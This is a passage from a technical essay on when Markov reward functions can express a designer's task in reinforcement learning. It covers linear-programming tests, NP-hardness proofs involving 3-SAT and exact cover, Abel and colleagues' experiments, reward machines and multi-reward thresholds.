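A reward that also depends on the next state avoids this contradiction. Taking an action in $s_1$ leads to $s_0$ in one environment and back to $s_1$ in the other, so Alice can set a separate reward for each case. She gives a reward of 0.9 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 1 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ if it leads to $s_0$, and 0.1 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ if the agent stays there. These rewards meet all her demands in both environments. They can no longer be replaced by their average over next states, because that average differs between the two environments.

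Even these rewards fail if the environments differ only in their discount factors. In the two-state world with discount factor $\gamma$, the tie requires $\Delta_0=\gamma\Delta_1$. If one environment has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5, $\Delta_1$ must again be zero. Bob learns nothing new from looking at the next state, because all transitions are the same in both environments.

The failure can also occur without exact ties. In the three-state cycle, let Alice rank 122 above 212, 212 above 221, and 211 above 122. With $\Delta_2$ defined in the same way for $s_2$, these rankings require $\Delta_0>\gamma\Delta_1>\gamma^2\Delta_2$ and $\gamma\Delta_1+\gamma^2\Delta_2>\Delta_0$. These inequalities have a solution for any single discount factor, but no solution works at both 0.9 and 0.1. If they hold at 0.9, then all three differences are positive, $\Delta_1$ is below $\Delta_0/0.9$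 and $\Delta_2$ is below $\Delta_0/0.81$. At 0.1, $\gamma\Delta_1+\gamma^2\Delta_2$ is then less than $0.124\,\Delta_0$, so the last inequality fails.

Theorem 4.7 shows that some tasks need different rewards in different environments. Other tasks, such as $\{\pi_{11}\}$ above, have one reward that works in several environments, so Abel and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the theorem that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Alice can use the pooled program to check whether her task has such a reward.

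### Rewards of 0 and 1

The restrictions so far have all been linear, but limiting rewards to finitely many values is not, since allowing only 0 and 1 excludes everything in between. In the two-state world, the ordering $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$, $\pi_{12}$, $\pi_{22}$ requires $a_1$ to have a positive advantage in both states and a larger weighted advantage in $s_1$. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, $a_1$ must earn exactly 1 more than $a_2$ in each state, and the greater weight of $s_0$ then puts $\pi_{12}$ above $\pi_{21}$. Adding a third value of 0.5 would be enough to produce the ordering.

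Theorem 4.5 of the 2021 paper shows that deciding such questions is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from satisfiability, one of the classic NP-hard problems. The input is a logical formula, and the question is whether its variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Abel and colleagues use monotone 3-SAT, in which no clause mixes plain and negated variables. An example with three variables is

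$$(p\ \text{or}\ q\ \text{or}\ r)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not } p\ \text{or not } q\ \text{or not } r),$$

which asks for at least one true variable and at least one false one.

The proof turns the formula into an environment and an ordering. The agent makes a single choice in the start state. Its action leads, possibly at random, to a terminal state, and the agent receives that state's reward of 0 or 1. A policy is therefore a single action, and its value is the expected reward of that action. The terminal states are T, F, and one state for each literal.

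| Action | Leads to | Alice's demand | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_T$ | T | above $a_F$ | T pays 1 and F pays 0 |
| $a_F$ | F | below $a_T$ | the same |
| $a_p$ | $p$ or not $p$, each with probability 1/2 | above $a_F$ and below $a_T$ | exactly one of the two pays 1 |
| $a_q$, $a_r$ | likewise for $q$ and $r$ | likewise | likewise |
| first clause | $p$, $q$ or $r$, each with probability 1/3 | above $a_F$ | at least one of the three pays 1 |
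| second clause | not $p$, not $q$ or not $r$, each with probability 1/3 | above $a_F$ | at least one of the three pays 1 |

A reward of 1 in a literal's state means the literal is true. The demands on $a_p$ ensure that $p$ and its negation have opposite truth values, and the demands on the clause actions ensure that every clause is true. A 0/1 reward therefore realises the ordering exactly when its values describe a satisfying assignment. For example, setting $p$ to true and the other two variables to false gives the clause actions values of 1/3 and 2/3.

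For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the translation needs $2n+3$ states, $n+m+2$ actions and $2n+m+1$ comparisons. The example has 9 states, 7 actions and 9 comparisons. Because the translation is this short, an algorithm that could quickly decide whether an ordering has a 0/1 reward could also quickly decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The problem is hard even though Alice makes only a few comparisons per variable and clause.

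The last row of the table corrects an error in the printed proof. For a negative clause, Abel and colleagues also send the agent to the states of the negated variables, but they require the action to rank below $a_T$. This forces at least one of the negations to be false, whereas the clause needs at least one to be true. Under the printed requirements, setting every variable to true always works, so the ordering would have a reward even if the formula had no satisfying assignment. Requiring the action to rank above $a_F$ instead repairs the proof. It also removes the need to restrict the proof to monotone formulas, because the same construction works for clauses that mix plain and negated variables.

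If Alice may use any real numbers, these orderings become trivial. She can set the reward to 1 in T, 0 in F and 1/2 in every literal's state, which gives all the other actions a value of 1/2. The linear program finds such a reward at once, but we can't learn anything about the formula from it, because a reward of 1/2 doesn't make a literal true or false.

The problem stays hard on a finer scale as long as the scale's values are fixed in advance. Suppose all rewards must be whole numbers from 1 to 5. Alice can add five terminal states and rank them strictly, which forces their rewards to be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If she ranks every literal's state below the one with reward 3, each literal's reward can only be 1 or 2, and these two values replace 0 and 1. Similar demands work for any finite scale with at least two values.

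By contrast, the problem is no harder when rewards can be any whole numbers than when they can be any real numbers. If the input consists of fractions, the linear program has a solution in fractions whenever it has one, and multiplying that solution by a common denominator turns every reward into a whole number. The difficulty arises when Alice can't use larger numbers or finer fractions as the problem grows.

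For equal realisation of an acceptable set, however, two values are enough if the reward may depend on the action. The allowed-actions reward uses only 0 and $-1$, and adding 1 to every entry makes it 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest. The two-value restriction that makes policy orderings hard therefore doesn't exclude any acceptable set that such a reward could otherwise equally realise.

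NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size, so small problems may still be manageable. If each state-action pair gets a reward of 0 or 1, the textbook grid has $2^{36}$ possible reward functions, about 69 billion, and a computer could check them all. Each additional cell with four moves multiplies that number by 16.

### Acceptable sets described by a formula

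Satisfiability also shows what can go wrong if Alice describes her acceptable set instead of listing it. For any formula, suppose an agent has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and cycles through one state for each variable and two extra states, $u$ and $w$, whichever actions it takes. In a variable's state, $a_1$ means "true" and $a_2$ means "false". Alice accepts a policy if it takes $a_1$ in both $u$ and $w$, or if it takes $a_2$ in both and its actions in the variable states make the formula true.

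If no assignment makes the formula true, only the first case occurs, and a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $u$ and $w$ and 0 for everything else realises the set. If some assignment does make it true, four policies follow that assignment in the variables' states. Alice accepts the two that take the same action in $u$ and $w$ and rejects the two that take different actions. This is the XOR example in reverse. An equal mixture of the accepted pair again has the same visitation vector as an equal mixture of the rejected pair, so no reward can separate them. A reward therefore exists exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

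The description is about as long as the formula, so an algorithm that decides the question in time polynomial in that length would give a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability. Alice's rule about the fire avoids this problem because it restricts the action in each state separately, whereas the rule in this example lets the right action in $u$ depend on what the policy does in other states.

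### The smallest change to an existing reward

In practice, a designer often starts with a reward that already serves some purpose and wants to change it as little as possible. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of this problem. Some actions in some states are inadmissible, and a policy is admissible if it takes only admissible actions in the states it reaches. The designer changes the old reward $\overline R$ to a new reward $R$ so that every policy within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum is admissible. The size of the change is the Euclidean distance between the two rewards.

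Their condition is weaker than Alice's. The near-optimal policies have to be admissible, but other admissible policies may do badly, even worse than inadmissible ones. So if at least one policy is admissible, the designer can always succeed by giving its actions enough reward, and the only question is how little reward she needs.

This question is NP-hard even to answer approximately. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with a cost of at most some number $\xi$ from problems with a cost above

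$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

The result holds for every fixed $\epsilon>0$ and every fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within this factor of the lowest cost could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. With 10,000 state-action pairs and $p=0.1$, the factor is about 63, and it grows without limit as environments get larger.

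The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover. Given $3k$ elements and a collection of triples, the task is to choose $k$ triples that together contain every element exactly once. With the elements 1 to 6 and the triples $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{3,4,5\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$, the first and third triples solve it. Banihashem and colleagues build an environment with one state for each element and one for each triple. In an element's state, the agent can take an inadmissible action or move to the state of any triple that contains the element.

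Under the old reward, the inadmissible action is slightly too close to the best alternative. The designer can fix this by adding 1 to the reward in the state of some triple that contains the element. She can't do this for every triple, because in one further state an inadmissible action leads to a random triple's state, and that action becomes too attractive if the rewards for the triples add up to much more than $k$. If an exact cover exists, adding 1 for each of its $k$ triples satisfies every requirement with a total change of size $\sqrt{k}$. Otherwise the designer has to change rewards in other states. The construction includes many copies of those states, and she has to repeat the change in every copy, which makes the total change large.

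### Where the difficulty comes from

The number of admissible policies can't alone explain the difficulty, although it can be exponential and Banihashem and colleagues give it as the reason. Ordinary planning also picks the best of exponentially many policies, yet deciding whether any of them reaches a given value reduces to a linear program in polynomial time, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* recounts.

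The problem also stays easy if the only added requirement is that the new reward be as close as possible to an old one. Suppose the old reward in the two-state world is 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ and 0 for everything else, and Alice wants $\pi_{11}$ to beat every other policy by at least 1. She minimises the sum of the squared changes subject to $5.263\,\Delta_0\geq1$ and $4.737\,\Delta_1\geq1$. This is a convex quadratic program, which algorithms also solve in polynomial time. In $s_0$, the optimal solution raises the reward for $a_1$ from 0 to 0.595 and lowers the reward for $a_2$ from 1 to 0.405. In $s_1$, it sets the two rewards to 0.106 and $-0.106$. The Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards is 0.855.

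The problem is hard because the designer must also choose which admissible policy to make optimal. For each policy, the suitable rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The full set of suitable rewards is the union of the sets for each policy, and an average of two rewards from different sets may belong to neither. The exact-cover construction uses this property, because each element has several possible triples and the cost depends on the combination chosen.

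If Alice had a short explicit list of admissible policies, she could try making each one optimal and keep the best result. Each attempt has constraints for exponentially many inadmissible policies, but she doesn't need to write them all out. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for convex problems, only needs a routine that finds a violated constraint, which here means finding the best policy that isn't on the list. Alice can divide the unlisted policies into at most $|\Pi_G||S||A|$ groups. Each group fixes the actions in some states and leaves the actions in the others free, so finding its best policy is ordinary planning.

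The choice of winner also disappears if every admissible policy has to beat every inadmissible one by $\epsilon$. If all policies reach all states, the ellipsoid method works here too. To find a violated constraint, Alice compares the worst admissible policy with the best policy that takes a given inadmissible action, for each inadmissible action. The hardness therefore comes from combining a penalty for departing from an old reward, a free choice of winner, and a short description that allows exponentially many winners.

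Banihashem and colleagues identify two easier cases. In the first, actions don't affect transitions, so the designer can treat each state separately. In each state she favours the admissible action with the highest old reward, raises its reward, and lowers every competing reward above a certain threshold to that threshold. The calculation for $s_0$ above is an example, with a threshold of 0.405. In the second, the designer has already chosen which policy should win, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose solution is within a known bound of the optimum. According to *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen showed in 2009 that a linear program can find a reward that induces one specific policy.

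For the general problem, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that performs best under the old reward and estimates how much the reward must change to make that policy optimal. The objective, where lower is better, is the size of this change minus the policy's performance under the old reward. The search then forbids one of the policy's actions at a time, finds the best remaining admissible policy, and switches to it if that improves the objective. In three small navigation tasks, the search reached objective values of 1.59, 3.82 and 7.92, compared with 1.59, 14.96 and 9.46 for the initial policy. The search never does worse than its starting point, but by the hardness theorem, no bound of the kind above can hold for it in general unless P equals NP.

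A limited budget creates a similar difficulty. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), a principal with a fixed budget pays bonuses to an agent that has its own reward. Finding the bonuses that benefit the principal most is NP-hard. The proof uses a series of decisions in which the agent loses $c_i$ by doing what the principal wants and the principal gains $v_i$. If the budget can't cover all the losses, the principal has to choose which decisions to pay for. With losses of 2, 3 and 4, gains of 3, 4 and 6 and a budget of 5, paying for the first two decisions brings a gain of 7, while paying for the third, which has the largest gain, brings only 6. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

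*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* credits the same paper with a polynomial-time algorithm that finds approximately optimal bonuses, so this version is easier to approximate than the one with admissible policies. It uses a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, for its own budget problem, where the bonuses depend only on the state and can't be negative. Such programs can express choices between alternatives, which ordinary linear programs can't, but no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

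## How often does a reward exist, and can an agent learn from it?

The linear program determines whether a suitable reward exists for one set of acceptable policies at a time. To see how often one exists, Abel and colleagues ran the program on random acceptable sets in small environments. They then gave one of the resulting rewards to a learning agent and observed what it learned.

### Two hundred random lists at a time

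Each data point in the first experiment is the share of 200 random acceptable sets that have a reward, measured once for equal realisation and once for range realisation. Unless stated otherwise, the environment has four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a transition function drawn at random. Abel and colleagues varied six quantities, one at a time:

- the number of actions;
- the number of states, from 2 to 6;
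- the discount factor, from 0 to 1;
- the number of policies on the list, from 1 to 5;
- the entropy of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable the next state is;
- the spread of the list, meaning how much its policies differ from one another.

To control how much the policies differed, they drew a reference policy and made the others by flipping a weighted coin in each state. On heads, the new policy got a randomly chosen action in that state, and on tails it kept the reference policy's action. When the chance of heads was low, the new policies were nearly identical to the reference.

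The share was below 100% in nearly every setting, which Abel and colleagues take as evidence that impossible tasks are not just "manufactured corner cases". They also found that clearly more sets were realisable in the range sense than in the other sense. The share fell as the lists got longer and, most strikingly, as they became more spread out. They warn that such trends are probably specific to the chosen environments. According to their appendix, changing other settings mostly moved the curves up or down.

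### What the theory predicts

For lists of two policies, no sampling is needed. If every policy reaches every state, a pair has a reward exactly when its policies differ in one state. The share of such pairs is the number of one-state neighbours of a policy divided by the number of other policies:

$$\frac{|S|(|A|-1)}{|A|^{|S|}-1}.$$

With four states and three actions, this gives $8/80$, the 10% found earlier. A sample of 200 pairs should contain about 20 that have a reward, usually between 12 and 28.

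| States | Actions | Pairs with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.6% |

The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so the share should be the same for every value strictly between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first action counts, so every policy ties with 26 others and no pair has a reward.

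Entropy should matter only at its lowest value. When every transition has positive probability, every policy reaches every state, and the share of pairs with a reward is 10%. In a deterministic environment, a policy can miss some states, and it then ties with an unlisted policy that differs only in what it does in those states. If the next states in such an environment are picked at random, the average share drops to about 0.5%.

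The formula also explains the effect of spread. Consider a list of a reference policy and one altered copy, and assume that the randomly chosen action can be the same as the old one. The list has a reward if the copy differs in at most one state. The probability of that is 98% when the coin lands heads 10% of the time, 59% when it lands heads half the time, and 11% when it always lands heads. So for short lists, the fall that Abel and colleagues found is not specific to their environments.

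### A gap that pairs cannot produce

The reported gap between equal and range realisation is harder to explain. According to the appendix, lists contain two policies unless stated otherwise, and the two conditions give the same result for lists of that size.

With three or more actions, a pair of policies has a range realisation exactly when it has an equal realisation, even in environments where some policies miss some states. A pair with a range realisation must be connected, so its policies differ in exactly one state. Both policies must also reach every state, because otherwise an unlisted policy that differs from one of them only in an unreached state would tie with it. Any fringe policy therefore reaches a state where it takes an action that neither listed policy takes. By the allowed-actions test, the pair then has an equal realisation too.

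A few lines later, the same appendix describes a different procedure, in which the size of each list is first drawn at random between 1 and the number of policies, here 81. This produces a small gap. If every policy reaches every state, about 2.6% of such lists have an equal realisation and about 4% have a range realisation. In a sample of 200, that is roughly five lists against eight, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. The appendix also says that the other curves would shift down if the lists had more than two policies, which suggests that two was the actual default.

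Longer lists chosen for their spread can produce a large gap. Suppose a list has a reference policy and two altered copies, and the coin lands heads 30% of the time. If each copy differs from the reference in one state, and the two states are different, the list has a range realisation but no equal one. The same holds if one copy differs in one state and the other repeats that change and adds a second. Together these cases have a probability of about 16%. According to the appendix, a widely spread set will probably contain many different policies, so this experiment may well have used more than two.

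A clear gap is therefore believable where Abel and colleagues varied the spread, and a slight one where they varied the length of the list. Their extended abstract repeats the claim of a gap and still includes both of those experiments and the one on entropy. For lists of two policies, a gap would have to come from the computation, possibly from rounding if the code accepted any margin above zero.

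The experiment shows that failures are common among arbitrary lists. Sampling lists uniformly can't show how common they are among tasks people want, because people don't pick policies at random. The 10% is therefore not the chance that a designer's task has a reward. Avoiding the fire and circling the block in either direction are equally natural tasks, but only the first has a reward.

### Learning in the textbook grid

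In the second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from a designed reward. They used the textbook grid, where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and an episode can end in a fire or at a goal. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.65 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.175.

Alice accepts two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. In the cell to the left of the fire, moving up risks a slip to the right into the fire. The safe action is to push left against the wall. The agent then stays put most of the time and eventually slips up or down, with no risk of entering the fire.

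A reward exists for this pair, so the two policies must differ in exactly one of the nine cells. The experiment therefore tests learning on a task that is already known to have a reward and whose two solutions are nearly identical.

The learner is Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates one estimate:

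$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+0.1\,\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. During training, the agent follows it 80% of the time and picks a random action otherwise. Each run had 250 episodes of 10 steps, and Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the designed reward with the ordinary one, which gives $+1$ for entering the goal and $-1$ for entering the fire.

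After every episode, they compared the greedy policy with the nearest acceptable policy. The score is the fraction of cells reached by the greedy policy in which both policies choose the same action, so a score of 1 means the greedy policy behaves exactly like one of the two acceptable policies.

The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the ordinary reward, it learned more slowly by this measure and levelled off slightly lower. Abel and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the two rewards making different policies optimal.

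The comparison can't show that designed rewards are easier to learn from in general, because Alice's list determines both the designed reward and the score. The ordinary reward is unrelated to the list, so an agent that maximised it perfectly could still score below 1. According to the appendix, neither reward is necessarily better, because they "just convey different kinds of objectives". The defence of the measure is that progress should be judged against Alice's task, not the reward. This is reasonable if the question is whether Bob has done what Alice wanted.

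All mistakes also count equally in the score. If the greedy policy reaches all nine cells, one wrong action gives a score of $8/9\approx0.89$, whether it slightly delays the agent in a far corner or sends it into the fire.

A fairer test of learning speed would compare two rewards that realise the same list. It could also record how often each agent reaches the goal and how often it burns, since these measures are defined independently of both rewards. The experiment still shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can use a reward from the linear program to find an acceptable policy within 2,500 steps, which the theorems don't guarantee.

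### Why not just give Bob the policy?

To run the program on an acceptable set, Alice must know every transition probability and list every acceptable policy. But then she could give Bob one of those policies, and he wouldn't need to learn. In the grid, the agent learned quickly from the designed reward, which is consistent with this objection. Abel and colleagues say this was to be expected, given how much knowledge the list contains.

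Their paper offers two replies. First, as in the story of Alice and Bob, Alice may know far more than Bob can represent, since he has to learn through interaction, using a restricted class of models. Second, the procedure is meant for analysing what reward can express, whether or not anyone would use it to design rewards.

The theorems assume that Bob can follow any policy on Alice's list, which weakens the reply about his limits. Suppose she accepts only $\pi_{12}$ in the two-state world, and gives a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and for $a_2$ in $s_1$, and $-1$ for the other two state-action pairs. This reward realises her list, and $\pi_{12}$ has a value of 10. If Bob cannot tell the states apart or remember his last action, his only deterministic policies are $\pi_{11}$, with a value of 0.526, and $\pi_{22}$, with a value of $-0.526$. He maximises his reward by always taking $a_1$, which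 Alice rejects.

So if Bob is limited enough to need a reward instead of instructions, he may also be too limited for the guarantee to apply. Alice could avoid this problem with a complete ordering of the policies, since Bob would then choose the one she likes best among those available to him, even if she didn't know which were available. But Markov rewards can express very few complete orderings.

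The objection is weaker against trajectory orderings. Alice can rank recordings without knowing the transition probabilities or being able to write a good policy. The reward that fits her rankings also scores behaviour she hasn't seen, though she may not agree with those scores.

The reply about expressivity is sound. If the answer is $\bot$, no Markov reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, so a designer adjusting her reward by hand would fail too. The impossibility results therefore matter even if nobody uses the procedure to build a reward. The objection does show that the procedure is an odd design tool for acceptable sets, at least in environments small enough for Alice to solve herself.

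### Speed and imperfect learners

When the program returns a reward, Alice knows how the policies rank, but not how long Bob will take to find a good one. The problem leaves out learning, an assumption that the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) list as "Ignore learning dynamics".

Two rewards for the same task can differ greatly in this respect. For example, suppose an environment has ten states in a row, each with one right and one wrong action. The right action moves the agent to the next state, or from the last state back to the start. The wrong action sends it back to the start from any state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes the right action in every state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

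She could give a reward of 1 for the right action in the last state and nothing elsewhere. An agent that begins by choosing at random must then make ten right choices in a row before it gets any reward, which takes 2,046 steps on average. Or she could give a reward of 1 for every right action, and the agent would get its first reward after two steps on average. Both rewards realise her list with a margin of 0.595, so she can't tell from the margin which one Bob will learn from faster.

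A small margin can also slow learning because returns are noisy. Suppose each policy's return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, and an acceptable policy beats an unacceptable one by 0.01 on average. To estimate that difference with a standard error of half its size, Bob has to run each policy about 80,000 times. If the difference is ten times smaller, he needs a hundred times as many runs. With a fixed learning rate, as in the grid experiment, Q-learning's estimates also never stop fluctuating, so it may keep switching between two actions whose values are nearly equal.

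If Bob learns imperfectly, the margin still guarantees that any deterministic policy whose start-state value is less than $\epsilon$ below the best is acceptable. How much this helps depends on the reward. In the ten-state example, rewarding every right action is easier to learn from than rewarding only the last one, but it makes some unacceptable policies nearly as valuable as the perfect one. The perfect policy is worth 10, and a policy that goes wrong only in the last state is worth 9.405. A Bob who settles for 94% of the maximum may choose that second policy, although Alice rejects it. If she rewards only the right action in the last state, every unacceptable policy is worth 0, so he would not settle for one.

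The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is still exploring. In the grid experiment, the agent picked a random action on a fifth of its steps, but the score measured only the greedy policy, so those actions didn't count. In the cell to the left of the fire, the acceptable action never leads into the fire. But an agent that has learned that action perfectly and keeps exploring at the same rate still has a 5% chance of entering the fire on each step it takes from that cell.

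## What can a designer do when no reward exists?

When the linear program returns $\bot$, the impossibility certificate shows Alice which acceptable and unacceptable policies make a reward impossible. For the XOR set $\{\pi_{12},\pi_{21}\}$, these are all four policies. Alice can change her list until no certificate remains, or keep it and communicate it to Bob another way.

### Changing the list

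If a list fails only because its policies cannot tie, Alice can keep it and settle for range realisation. Otherwise she has to move one of the certificate's policies on or off the list, because the certificate stays valid as long as its acceptable policies stay on the list and its unacceptable ones stay off it. In the three-state cycle, the list 111, 112, 122, 222 failed because 111 and 222 together match 121 and 212. Dropping 112 doesn't help because it isn't in the certificate, but dropping 222 leaves three policies that have a range realisation.

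One move may not be enough. Suppose Alice accepts the policies in that cycle that take $a_2$ an even number of times: 111, 122, 212 and 221. Adding or dropping any single policy produces a new certificate. Two moves are enough, dropping 111 and adding 222. She then accepts every policy that takes $a_2$ in at least two states, and a reward of 1 for $a_2$ in every state realises that list.

For the XOR set, moving one policy is enough to make a suitable reward possible. However, if Alice adds $\pi_{11}$ to the acceptable set, any suitable reward must favour $a_1$ in both states, which makes $\pi_{11}$ the best policy. If Bob maximises that reward perfectly, he will choose a policy that Alice originally rejected.

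If she drops $\pi_{21}$ instead, any suitable reward must favour $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$. Bob's best policy is now $\pi_{12}$, as she wanted, but $\pi_{21}$ becomes the worst because it takes the wrong action in both states. This does no harm if Bob finds the optimum, but if he can't carry out $\pi_{12}$, the reward steers him away from $\pi_{21}$, which Alice would also have been happy with.

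### Letting the state remember

In the XOR task, Bob must take different actions in $s_0$ and $s_1$, but he reaches the same $s_1$ whichever action he takes in $s_0$. Alice can split $s_1$ into two states, one that Bob enters after $a_1$ and one that he enters after $a_2$. She gives a reward of 1 for $a_2$ in the first state, 1 for $a_1$ in the second and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable policies then earn $0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots\approx4.737$, and the other two earn 0.

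This reward is Markov in the enlarged environment but depends on history in the original one. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) compares planning methods that all rely on this kind of translation from history-dependent to Markov rewards. A fixed rule in the enlarged environment may be a rule with memory in the original.

Alice also has to rewrite her list. The enlarged environment has three states and eight deterministic policies. An agent never enters the state reserved for the action it did not take in $s_0$, so $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ now each have two versions that behave identically. If she lists only one version of each, the unlisted versions tie with them and the program still returns $\bot$, so she has to list all four.

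Storing the full history is rarely practical. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), naively storing histories of length $H$ can expand the state space by up to the order of $(|S|+|A|)^H$. With the nine cells and four moves of the textbook grid, that is about $1.4\times10^{11}$ for $H=10$. Usually the state needs to record only what the task depends on. The robot that may circle a block either way needs to remember only which way it has been going.

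A reward machine describes such a memory compactly. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for changing state after each step the agent takes, and a Markov reward attached to each transition. If the task is to always move in the same direction, its states only need to record the agent's previous move. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) combines a reward machine with an environment by pairing their states. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the standard methods apply to it.

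Pairing environment states with automaton states can greatly increase the number of states. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses a separate automaton for each rewarded condition and records the position of every automaton in the enlarged state. Ten two-state automata can therefore multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Bob needs access to the memory too. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't been served. If the robot's state omits the earlier request, it will learn to behave suboptimally. A designer can work out a larger state in advance, but that doesn't help a robot whose state variables are fixed. The paper offers algorithms that learn the missing features from experience. In a similar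 example from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the agent sees an image of a grid that shows the item it is standing on but not the items it visited before.

### When no memory is long enough

Suppose an agent serves one customer per run and either offers a discount or doesn't. The customer is equally likely to be new or returning. Alice only wants the agent to treat both kinds of customer alike, so she accepts "always offer" and "never offer" and rejects the two policies that offer a discount to just one kind.

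No reward based on the history separates these policies, because an equal mixture of the acceptable policies and an equal mixture of the unacceptable ones each produce every combination of customer and action in a quarter of the runs. A run contains only one customer, so even a complete record of it can't show how the agent would have treated the other kind of customer.

Alice can recognise such cases by comparing the histories that the certificate's two mixtures produce. If each history has the same probability under both mixtures, extra memory is useless. In the XOR example, the probabilities differ after two steps, so remembering the previous action removes the certificate. On other lists, removing one certificate may leave others.

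### Several rewards with thresholds

Miura keeps the same states and uses several Markov rewards instead of one. Each reward has a threshold, and a policy is feasible if its start-state value under every reward is at least that reward's threshold. The rewards realise Alice's task if every good policy is feasible and no bad policy is.

Two rewards are enough for the XOR set. Both assign 0 to $a_1$. The first assigns 1 to $a_2$ and has a threshold of 2, and the second assigns $-1$ to $a_2$ and has a threshold of $-8$. Together they require the discounted number of times the agent takes $a_2$ to lie between 2 and 8.

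| Policy | Value if $a_2$ pays 1 | Value if $a_2$ pays $-1$ | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0 | 0 | no |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 4.737 | $-4.737$ | yes |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 5.263 | $-5.263$ | yes |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 10 | $-10$ | no |

Miura proves in Corollary 1 that suitable rewards and thresholds always exist if all the policies are deterministic and no good policy has the same visitation vector as a bad one. The designer never needs more rewards than there are bad policies. The proof uses the fact that a deterministic policy's visitation vector is never a mixture of other visitation vectors.

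Alice can also write the rewards down directly. For each bad policy, she defines a reward function that gives 0 for the actions that policy takes and 1 for all others. The bad policy then has a value of 0. Every good policy takes a different action in some state it reaches, so its value is positive. The threshold is the lowest value among the good policies.

This method also solves the customer example, because a policy's value is an average over runs. The first reward is 1 for a discount to a new customer and $-1$ for a discount to a returning one. The second reward has the signs reversed, and both thresholds are 0.

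Miura points out that one reward can exclude several bad policies at once, so the bound may be far too high. Under the conditions of Corollary 1, a list of two acceptable policies never needs more than two rewards. Almost all rewards that give both policies the same value $v$ give every unacceptable policy a different value, because the line through the two policies' visitation vectors contains no third corner of the polytope. Alice can use one such reward with threshold $v$, and its negative with threshold $-v$. For two acceptable policies in the textbook grid, this reduces the number of rewards from Miura's bound of 262,142 to two. However, some unacceptable policy may have a value so close to $v$ that Bob cannot tell he has missed the target.

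Thresholds also let through randomised policies that Alice never judged. A policy that takes $a_2$ a quarter of the time in both states has a discounted count of 2.5, so it is feasible even though it mostly repeats $a_1$. Alice can exclude it by narrowing the range to between 4.737 and 5.263. She can't exclude a policy that chooses its action by a fair coin flip at every step, because its visitation vector is the average of the two acceptable policies' vectors and so meets every threshold that both of them meet.

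Finally, Bob has to satisfy constraints instead of maximising one number. Alice can't avoid this by merging the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of all policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ordering. Ordering policies by the number of thresholds they meet fails this condition, except in the trivial case where all policies meet the same thresholds.

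### Scoring whole runs

Subramani and colleagues use the XOR example to compare other ways of stating an objective. They rank $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ equally, and above $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, which they also rank equally. Their agent starts in either state with equal probability, but the constructions below also work when it always starts in $s_0$.

Markov rewards can't express this ordering, and neither can regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. For a deterministic policy, the term for taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ is the same whatever the policy does in $s_0$, so it acts like another Markov reward. Three other formalisms succeed:

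- A reward machine remembers the previous action and pays 1 whenever the next one differs from it.
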